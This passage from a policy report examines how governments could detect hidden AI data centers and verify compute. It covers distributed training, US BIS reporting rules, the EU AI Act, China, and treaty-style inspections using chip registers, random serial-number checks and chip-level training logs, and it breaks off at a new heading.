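The first column shows why detection depends heavily on the rule a government wants to enforce. Investigators have a reasonable chance of finding a site that can perform 10^27 FLOP within a year. They have almost no chance of finding every group of 100 chips, yet such a group could exceed the 10^24 limit in five months. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the point at which a policy stops working, and they expect the search for hidden sites to reach it first. Better algorithms make the problem worse because they reduce the compute needed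 for a given ability.

### Training across several sites

All of this assumes that a training run takes place at one site, but developers can also divide a run between data centers that exchange results over a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several groups of, say, 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Twenty such groups of H100s would have as many chips as the 100,000-chip site, and each would draw roughly 5 to 7 megawatts, which is in the range where Clymer's test had no data.

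A hidden training run could be spread over several sites, so it could be larger than any single site that could be hidden. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centers, and they give this as one reason to track chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Dividing chips between twenty sites makes each site harder to see but doesn't change the number of chips missing from the sales records.

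When the work is divided between sites, chips can lose time waiting for each other because connections between sites are much slower than those inside a cluster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, simulated such networks in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). The simulation led MIRI to widen its proposed rules to cover more small clusters. But it extrapolates from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried, so its cost estimates are uncertain.

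More sites also give investigators more chances to find one. If they had a 5 percent chance of finding each of twenty sites, independently of the others, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. That site could lead them to the rest through its staff, suppliers or network connections. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a large network of this kind secret if governments had already located most existing chips, protected informants and could inspect suspicious sites, but few of those conditions hold today.

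### What intelligence agencies and informants could add

Clymer's test and Epoch AI's database show what a few researchers can find with public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect sites well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this possibility and say the true limit is hard to estimate from public information.

The smuggling cases support the view that governments know more than the public. The two largest involve chips equal to about 141,000 and 111,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, so either could fill a site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range. They came to light through business records, Nvidia's site visits, prosecutors and journalists, not through satellite image searches. In the larger case, which involves Supermicro servers, the US Commerce Department had stopped shipments to the suspected buyer long before an indictment made the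 allegations public.

These cases can't show how many others went undetected. Even after investigators learn that chips are missing, they still have to find the building.

A data center needs builders, electricians and technicians, any of whom could reveal its location. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and note that there is strong precedent for them. A smaller data center employs fewer people, so it has fewer potential informants.

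*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI floods other channels with noise and disinformation. It also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where officers will operate, which would make sources harder to recruit and meet.

Technical methods other than photography are better at confirming a suspected site than at finding an unknown one. Instruments can pick up vibrations, noise or electromagnetic signals from computing equipment, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepted internet traffic reveals little about a training run at a single site, because most of the data moves inside the building. Thermal satellites can cover more ground, but computers used for other purposes also give off heat. For example, SatVu (2025) published an image of a large data center in Texas that belongs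 to a bitcoin mining company.

Some proposals for preventing a dangerous AI race depend on how well these methods work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses a strategy in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence. According to the article, it is safe to assume that China already monitors American AI companies and government laboratories. But watching known organizations is easier than discovering a project whose existence is secret.

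## What governments have required companies to report

Governments can require owners to declare their AI data centers instead of searching for them. The United States collected declarations of large clusters in 2024, under an order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union requires developers to record how much computation they use to train a model. Other laws cover companies based on training compute but don't require anyone to report it.

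### The American order of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful AI models had to describe their training activities, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

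The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry toward national defense needs. Under the Act, officials can demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records and premises. They can also collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had already used this power to survey manufacturers. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

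BIS sent its first mandatory AI survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The answers were meant to give the government key information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) reports that companies had notified the department of their safety test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they had. The department named no company and gave no number of clusters or chips. Some officials therefore knew more in 2024 because of the survey, but it added almost nothing to the public record.

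### The quarterly rule proposed in 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed to replace the single survey with regular reports. The draft in the Federal Register (2024) applied to American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have to notify BIS every quarter if they had done either of these things, or planned to within six months:

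- conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquired, developed or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, and with its machines connected by data center networking faster than 300 gigabits per second

The notification would be a short email. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to clarify anything still unclear. A company that later had nothing to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop contacting BIS.

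The draft required BIS to ask companies about training activities, safety tests, and the ownership and protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It didn't mention a cluster's location or speed, so BIS could decide whether to ask about them. It presumably would have, because the order required companies to report both.

Companies' answers to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have been confidential. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. The Act also allows inspections, but the draft rule didn't provide for any, so BIS would have relied on what companies reported.

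### Converting the cluster threshold into chips

An H100 performs 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster would cross the threshold at

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s.

The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so the number of chips needed to reach the threshold doubles to about 101,000. Both figures exclude sparsity, a shortcut that lets Nvidia's chips skip some multiplications by zero. Nvidia often advertises speeds that include sparsity, and at those speeds 25,000 H100s would be enough. BIS ruled out using those speeds by specifying "without sparsity".

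It didn't specify the number format, though. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest format the chip supports, while "for AI training" suggests one that developers train with. The difference in speed is larger for newer chips, which also support 4-bit numbers, a format introduced mainly for inference.

| Chips needed to cross the threshold | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | not supported |
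| GB200 (Blackwell) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Larkfield's 50,000 H100s would put it about 1 percent below the 8-bit threshold, so the cluster would not have to be declared. Its tenant would still have to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations, which the cluster could complete in about a month. BIS would then know about the training run but have no declaration of the cluster, though the answers to its follow-up questions might reveal it.

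### Which sites would be above it

The 8-bit threshold corresponds to about 73 megawatts of IT power for a cluster of H100s and 42 megawatts for one of GB200s. The 96 sites in Epoch AI's database average 157 megawatts, so most are probably large enough to meet it. If BIS meant 16-bit speed, the thresholds would be 147 and 84 megawatts, and many more sites would fall below them, because a few very large campuses raise the average.

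Abilene would qualify on either reading. Each of its eight buildings holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents, so each could cross the threshold alone. At Google's Omaha site, the first building (40,000 H100-equivalents) would be too small to meet the threshold at 8-bit speed, but the third (111,000) would be large enough. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 81,000, also exceeds the threshold at 8-bit speed, but a Chinese company operating in China does not have to report to BIS.

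The networking condition reduces the number of declarable clusters, because smaller groups of machines with slow links between them don't count as one cluster, even if they are in the same building and their combined capacity far exceeds 10^20 operations per second. BIS described the machines in a cluster as "transitively connected", which means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster. Standard H100 servers have a 400-gigabit connection for each chip and would easily meet the required speed. An operator could avoid reporting by deliberately slowing the links, but this would make large training runs less efficient.

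The draft is also unclear about whether 300 gigabits refers to a single link or to everything that connects a server. Amazon's rental servers with eight H100s have a total of 3,200 gigabits per second, which customers see as 32 network cards of 100 gigabits each. They exceed 300 gigabits only if BIS adds the cards together. Google's TPUv7 chips come in groups of up to 9,216 with their own internal network. One full group reaches 4.25 × 10^19 operations per second, less than half the computing threshold, so whether Google had to report would depend on how it connects the groups to each other.

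The 2024 draft was broader than the order in one respect. The order's interim definition of a cluster required a connection speed of only 100 gigabits per second, but all the machines had to be in a single data center. BIS's draft raised the required speed and dropped the single-site condition, so two campuses with a fast enough connection might have counted as one cluster.

### What became of the proposal

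President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025. This removed the instruction to collect the reports but didn't formally withdraw the draft rule, which BIS had based on the Defense Production Act as well as the order. In September 2025 the government's regulatory agenda still listed the draft at the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025).

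That listing is weak evidence that BIS intended to finish the rule. The agenda covers actions that agencies expect to take over the next 12 months (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, 2026), but agencies often miss those dates. The same agenda put the repeal of a Biden-era chip export rule at its final stage, but BIS did not complete the repeal until November 2026.

BIS appears never to have issued the reporting rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) describes federal policy as largely voluntary. It focuses on an order Trump signed in June 2026, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model's cyberattack and cyberdefense capabilities before other partners get it. The order doesn't require anyone to report clusters or training compute.

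### Rules about who rents the chips

In January 2024, three days after the first survey, the Commerce Department proposed a separate rule for American cloud operators. They would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers, as banks do, and report any transaction that they knew "results or could result" in a foreign customer training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability. An operator that rented 50,000 H100s to one foreign customer for several months would therefore find it hard to claim it didn't know.

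The Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud providers would have revealed the name of the user and something about the work, which satellite images and sales records can't show. But it covered only foreign customers, so Oracle would not have had to report OpenAI's use of its chips in Abilene. The rule had not taken effect by March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI laws. Members of Congress drafted a bill with a similar aim in January 2026, which suggests that cloud providers still did not have to report this information.

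The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used export law to close part of this gap in November 2026. Since 2009, the agency had held that renting out computing power wasn't an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore legally rent them in Malaysia. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers.

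BIS defined a significant volume as a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format:

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The H100 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, but the multiplier is twice as large, so the result is the same. The unit therefore avoids the ambiguity in the 2024 draft. The threshold is also about 66 times lower than the draft's. BIS counts linked data centers together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's work between several connected sites.

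Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. From each application, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should learn of a user that no public source would identify. The rule also adds a license requirement for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, for which BIS has published instructions.

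The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and a data center operator might describe other work that way. It also covers only exported chips, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so BIS learns nothing from it about, for example, a cluster in Ohio rented by an American developer.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to keep technical documentation that includes the computation used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they fall into the Act's highest risk category.

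The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The notification must include evidence that the model meets the threshold, and the developer may argue that the model nevertheless does not pose systemic risk. Larkfield's cluster could reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days.

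The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept two ways of calculating training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the average share of that speed they achieved. Or it can use the size of the model and its training data, which for a typical language model means multiplying the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text processed, and then by 6. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text would need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An official who had the inputs for both calculations could check whether the results agree.

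The energy figure offers another check on the compute figure. At 40 percent of peak 8-bit speed, 10^25 FLOP takes one H100 about 3.5 million hours and uses about 5 gigawatt-hours of IT power. A developer that declared 10^25 FLOP and 50 gigawatt-hours would need to explain the tenfold difference. But the Act allows a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from the compute, in which case the two figures agree automatically.

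Few people will see the documentation. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain it on request and must protect any trade secrets in it. The Commission has to publish a list of the models in the systemic-risk category, so the public may learn that a model probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP but not by how much.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for incorrect or misleading answers.

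The Act also applies to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe. But the documentation it requires doesn't include the data center's address or the owner of the chips. The EU's energy database covers data centers but not the models they train. An official with access to both would have no common reference number to connect a training run with a data center.

### State laws and bills in Congress

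California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. All covered developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law doesn't require developers to disclose training compute or report on their computing clusters.

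A developer's filing under SB 53 may indicate that it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but this isn't certain, because companies can voluntarily publish the same documents for smaller models. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect in January 2027, also concerns safety plans and incidents. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Like SB 53, it doesn't require a general declaration of compute.

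The bills in Congress mostly have the same focus. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain developers to report AI incidents to the Commerce Department. The Congressional Research Service also mentions a bill that would require some models to be evaluated before release, and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. None of these proposals is chiefly about compute, and the agency's summary doesn't suggest that any of them would create a register of clusters. The data center bill that Congress passed on December 1 comes closer to creating a register, but it concerns electricity.

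### China

Chinese officials probably know more about their country's large data centers than American officials know about theirs, because the Chinese state helps plan them. Large construction projects need an energy review before work begins, and local governments and state-owned telephone companies own or finance many computing centers. In 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a plan to connect the country's public computing resources and give each a standard identifier. The plan is meant to help customers find and rent spare capacity, but the system would also give officials an inventory of those resources.

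The public gets national totals. The ministry put China's "intelligent" computing power at 788 exaflop/s in mid-2025. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, as is usual in China, it equals about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of that year add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. Six months of growth could explain part of the difference. The official total may also leave out private clusters or chips that their owners don't want to disclose, but the ministry hasn't published enough detail to tell.

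In China, developers must register public chatbots and similar services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The published entries name the company and the service but don't give training compute. No published Chinese rule appears to require every private owner to report AI clusters above a set size, though officials may get the same information through less formal requests.

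### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who reports | What about compute | Threshold | To whom | Published? | Does anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey, 2024 (order revoked) | Developers chosen by BIS | Training plans and large clusters | 10^26 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | BIS | No | No known inspections |
| US quarterly rule (never final) | US persons and companies | The same, every quarter | The same, with 300-gigabit links | BIS | No | Follow-up questions only |
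| US remote-access rule, 2026 | Chip exporters and foreign data centers | Compute supplied to Chinese and other restricted customers | About 760 H100s | BIS | No | BIS reviews license applications |
| EU AI Act | Developers active in the EU | Training compute and energy, per model | 10^25 FLOP to notify; lower for documentation | Commission; national authorities on request | Only a list of models | Commission can demand documents and test models |
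| California and New York | Developers of large models | Nothing specific | 10^26 FLOP | State offices and the public | Safety plans, not compute | State officials enforce |
| China | Computing centers | Capacity and energy | No single published threshold | Ministries and local governments | National totals | Unclear |

### Objections to compulsory reports

American critics first attacked the order's legal basis. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, argued that the Defense Production Act is meant to increase production, not restrict companies. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, points out that broader worries, including discrimination and lost jobs, also drove the order. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* treated the Act's scope as an open question.

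The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reasonably justify requiring reports on clusters, because the Act explicitly covers studies of industrial capacity, and the number of companies with enough hardware to train a large model is a fact about industrial capacity. Reports on safety tests are harder to justify. BIS wrote that armed forces need reliable models, but it also promoted the rule as a way to ensure that AI meets "stringent standards for safety and reliability", which sounds more like ordinary product regulation. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law. The EU never had the problem because its legislature passed the AI Act.

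Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated the total work at 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million for the whole industry, about what Anthropic pays for 35 minutes of computing at Colossus 1. The true cost may well be higher, because answering detailed questions about security and testing requires highly paid staff, but even $10 million would be a trivial share of what the largest companies spend on computing.

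The danger of leaks is more serious. A government file listing every large cluster's location and protections, along with developers' future plans, would be an obvious target for spies. Confidentiality rules that stop officials from publishing the file would not protect it from hackers. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

But the risk differs a lot between the items. Anyone with satellite images can already find Abilene and estimate its power, so a foreign intelligence service would gain little from a declaration of its location and size. It would gain much more from a description of how a developer guards its model weights. A government that mainly wanted to know how much compute exists could collect locations and sizes without the security details, or keep the two in separate systems.

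The thresholds go out of date. For example, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below the American proposal's training threshold, although the largest clusters the company rents would still have been big enough to report. Omaar (2024) objected to BIS's reliance on these thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

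Officials can revise both thresholds. Biden's order instructed the Commerce Department to update its numbers regularly, and the European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. As developers learn to train good models with less computation, a training threshold has to fall to keep covering those models. Clusters, meanwhile, keep growing, so a fixed cluster threshold covers more of them. The cluster threshold equaled about half the capacity of the largest AI data center in September 2024, measured at 8-bit speed, and now equals 5 percent of the Abilene campus's capacity. Raising it would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would also exempt clusters that can train more capable models than any that existed when BIS wrote the rule.

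## Declarations checked by inspection

American and European reporting rules depend mostly on what companies write on a form. An inspector who can enter the data center can compare the form with the hardware. Governments have checked declarations of nuclear material and chemical weapons this way for decades, and most proposals for international AI agreements draw on that experience.

### Nuclear and chemical precedents

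Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, a country without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Operators keep accounts of what enters, leaves and remains at each site. Inspectors make routine visits to compare the accounts with the material, and seal containers so they don't have to measure the contents again. In countries that have accepted an extra agreement, available since 1997, inspectors can also visit other places to look for undeclared material.

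The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities using 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring AI training, reports that the agency had about 280 active inspectors in 2021.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also relies on declarations checked by inspection. Its members declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared chemical weapons in July 2023.

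The best-known failure of nuclear safeguards was in Iran. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iran had declared while the country secretly worked on uranium enrichment elsewhere. An Iranian opposition group in exile exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and the agency relied partly on satellite images and documents from member states in its later investigation. Under the rules at the time, Iran did not have to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so inspectors had no right to know about the construction before then.

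Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site in another member's territory. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because members feared the embarrassment of a mistaken accusation and thought that even a correct one might come too late.

Some features of these systems suit chips better than others:

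| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| How inspectors count it | By weighing and measuring, with some error | By counting items with serial numbers |
| Traces of past use | Particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth | None, unless the chip keeps a log |
| Difference between permitted and forbidden use | Degree of enrichment, which instruments can measure | Software and data on the same chips |
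| Useful life | Decades or longer | A few years |

Chips are easier to count than uranium. Some uranium always stays stuck in a plant's pipes, so the plant's records never balance exactly, whereas a chip is either in its server or missing. Learning what the chips have been used for is much harder. Shavit compares them to centrifuges, which can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material, but an inspector can at least test what comes out of a centrifuge.

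### From the declaration to the building plans

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, applies this model to chips. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. A milder agreement could use much of the same inspection system, since almost any rule about chip use requires inspectors to know where the chips are.

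The draft covers any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and need about 23 kilowatts of IT power. The 2024 US reporting proposal set a cluster threshold about 3,000 times as high. MIRI's researchers chose the low threshold because 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and how they are connected, and the country would update it every 90 days. Under the slower schedule projected in an appendix to the draft treaty, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but those of 16 only in the second year.

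The next step is to compare the register with the records of chip makers, distributors and server makers. For each owner, inspectors can calculate:

expected stock = chips received − chips passed on − chips certified as destroyed

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical cloud operator, bought 50,000 H100s, sold 1,000 to a university and destroyed 100 under supervision. It should have 48,900. If it declares 48,700, it has to explain the other 200. Larkfield can't just claim that they broke, because the draft treaty counts a broken chip as a working one until an inspector certifies its destruction. Without that rule, if 5 percent of chips failed each year, Larkfield could write off about 2,500 annually without anyone knowing whether they still worked.

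Sales records can be false too. A scheme like the one prosecutors allege at Supermicro would leave ordinary-looking invoices. Inspectors therefore need records from both the buyer and the seller, and eventually they have to look at the chips.

Before that, inspectors can check the building plans, as the IAEA does for nuclear plants. Larkfield's 50,000 H100s need 73 megawatts of IT power. If its plans show transformers and cooling for 100 megawatts, the building could hold about 18,600 more. The extra capacity may be for a planned expansion, but inspectors would know to recheck the halls that have it. They should see the plans before construction starts, given what Iran could legally build without declaring it.

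### What 300 random checks can find

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. They can pick serial numbers at random from the register and ask Larkfield to produce those chips. If a fraction d of the listed chips is missing, the chance that n random checks hit at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − d)^n

With 1 percent missing and 300 checks, that is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The same 300 checks do much worse when the gap is smaller:

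| Share of Larkfield's chips missing | Number missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 500 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 5 | 3% |

The total number of chips barely affects these probabilities, which makes it easier to inspect a whole country. But 1 percent of a national stock of 10 million chips is 100,000, twice the size of Larkfield's cluster. For the same 95 percent chance of detecting a gap of 10,000 chips, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks, and for a gap of 1,000 they would need about 30,000. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 30 inspectors could make 30,000 checks in a year.

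When Nvidia visited the Singapore company Megaspeed, more than a third of the imported GPUs were missing. Ten random checks against a list of serial numbers would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing a problem.

The arithmetic assumes that inspectors choose the chips and that nobody can prepare for their choice. If they save time by examining all eight chips in each server, a sample of 300 chips covers only 38 servers, and the chance of detecting a 1 percent gap falls from 95 to 32 percent when whole servers are missing. An operator with several sites could also move servers from one to the next ahead of the inspectors, unless the inspectors visit all sites at once or leave seals and cameras behind.

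Serial numbers help guard against chip substitution, which smugglers have reportedly used to fool inspectors. Shavit points out that the number is often burned into the chip, where an inspector can read it both electronically and by eye. An operator that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its building could remove the storage drives and send the selected servers to a neutral site for inspection.

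Inspectors who sample from the register can discover that a listed chip is missing, but not that an unlisted chip is present. To find unlisted chips, they have to pick chips at random from the racks and look up their serial numbers in the register. This works at a declared site, where they can walk through every hall, but not in a building that nobody has told them about.

### Chips that nobody declared

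The only figure that covers declared and undeclared chips together is the estimate of world production, which analysts calculate mostly from company revenue and prices. If a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is off by 5 percent, the error is

20,000,000 × 0.05 = 1,000,000 H100-equivalents.

That much compute could repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run in about two weeks if it were all in one place. More checks at declared sites would not reduce the error, because it comes from the production estimate.

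Inspectors can verify declared sites far better than they can find undeclared ones. A few thousand random checks could show that a country's register is accurate to within a fraction of a percent and still leave a million H100-equivalents elsewhere unaccounted for.

Under the draft treaty's challenge inspections, a country would have to open a suspected hidden site within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Removing 10,000 H100s in that time would be conspicuous, since they fill 1,250 servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each, and the cooling equipment would still be there. A cluster of 100 would fit in a van, so vehicle searches matter more for clusters of that size.

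The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If analysis of satellite images and electricity records left 500 suspicious buildings in one country, inspecting them all would take 25 years. Inspectors would need good intelligence to choose among them, and the draft relies heavily on national intelligence agencies and protected whistleblowers to provide it.

The treaty would also let the United States or China block a challenge inspection of its own territory, because an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be those two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it, so no single country can block it. MIRI's researchers presumably expect neither power to join without a veto, but these are the two countries with the most reason to inspect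 each other.

Tracking new chips from the factory would improve verification over time. The draft treaty would have monitors follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and testing to its installation at a declared site, and would halt production at plants where they couldn't do this. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring at the factory gate. For 13 years, it allowed American and Soviet inspectors to weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving former missile plants.

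If this worked, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and investigators would only have to find the old ones. Suppose tracking had begun at the end of 2025 with a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, and chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year:

| End of year | World total, millions of H100-equivalents | Untracked share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 5% |
| 2026 | 45 | 2.2% |
| 2027 | 108 | 0.9% |
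| 2028 | 264 | 0.4% |

Shavit expects old chips to matter less as new ones get faster. The draft treaty's commentary argues instead that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Which view is right depends on the agreement's purpose. A project with a million hidden chips would compete poorly with companies that have hundreds of millions, but under a ban on large training runs it might be the most powerful AI project in the world. Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. The commentary cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and gives this as one reason to restrict research as well.

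Untracked chips eventually wear out, but each year without tracking adds more, and nobody has yet begun tracking every chip. The Chinese supply chain would be the hardest to include in a tracking system. Outside estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of four, and foreign monitors could establish the true figure only with Beijing's permission.

### Finding out what the chips run

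An accurate count of the chips does not show how they are being used. Larkfield could be using its cluster to answer customers' questions or to train a model above the treaty's limit, and an inspector walking past the racks could not tell which.

Shavit proposes that chips record evidence of their work. At random moments, about once every ten days, built-in software would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory and compute a short fingerprint of it, called a hash. The developer would keep the copy and a record of how it trained the model. An inspector could later examine the chip, read the fingerprint and ask for the matching record. The inspector could then repeat parts of the training to test whether the record was genuine, ideally without seeing the developer's data.

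A large run uses many chips, so inspectors have to catch only one of them. For a 90 percent chance of doing so within 30 days of the end of a year-long run, Shavit's formula simplifies to roughly

inspections per year = 2.3 ÷ (share of chips used in the run × 0.95)

The 2.3 comes from the 90 percent target, and 0.95 is the chance that a chip recorded at least one fingerprint in the past 30 days. For a world stock of 10 million H100s working at full 16-bit speed, the results are:

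| Training limit | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Chip inspections per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 760,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 320 | 76,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 3,200 | 7,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 32,000 | 760 |

The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, because the first half of such a run breaks no rule. Even so, a handful of inspectors could enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP this way, while the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty would take hundreds. The main obstacle is the fingerprints, which in Shavit's design require logging software that operators can't disable. Many chips already sold lack the security features for it. The design also has no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modeling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

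*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six possible layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chip, as Shavit's does. Two use separate devices, one to intercept the data that chips exchange and the other to measure the chips' power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Ideally, each layer would be enough by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

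The power measurements would support what the researchers call compute accounting. Larkfield's 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Larkfield would declare which jobs used them, and inspectors would repeat a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the verified jobs accounted for 95 percent of the chip-hours, 1.8 million would remain unexplained. At 40 percent of peak speed, that is enough for about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft treaty's limit. At the same monthly rate, the unexplained chip-hours would take more than a year and a half to add up to 10^26 FLOP, so the method suits a high limit much better than a low one.

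Inspectors could make some uses of the chips impractical instead of finding out what the chips run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between them. The slow links could carry text from a chatbot but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. New training methods that need less communication would weaken this limit, which also wouldn't prevent harmful uses of a finished model.

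### How ready these methods are

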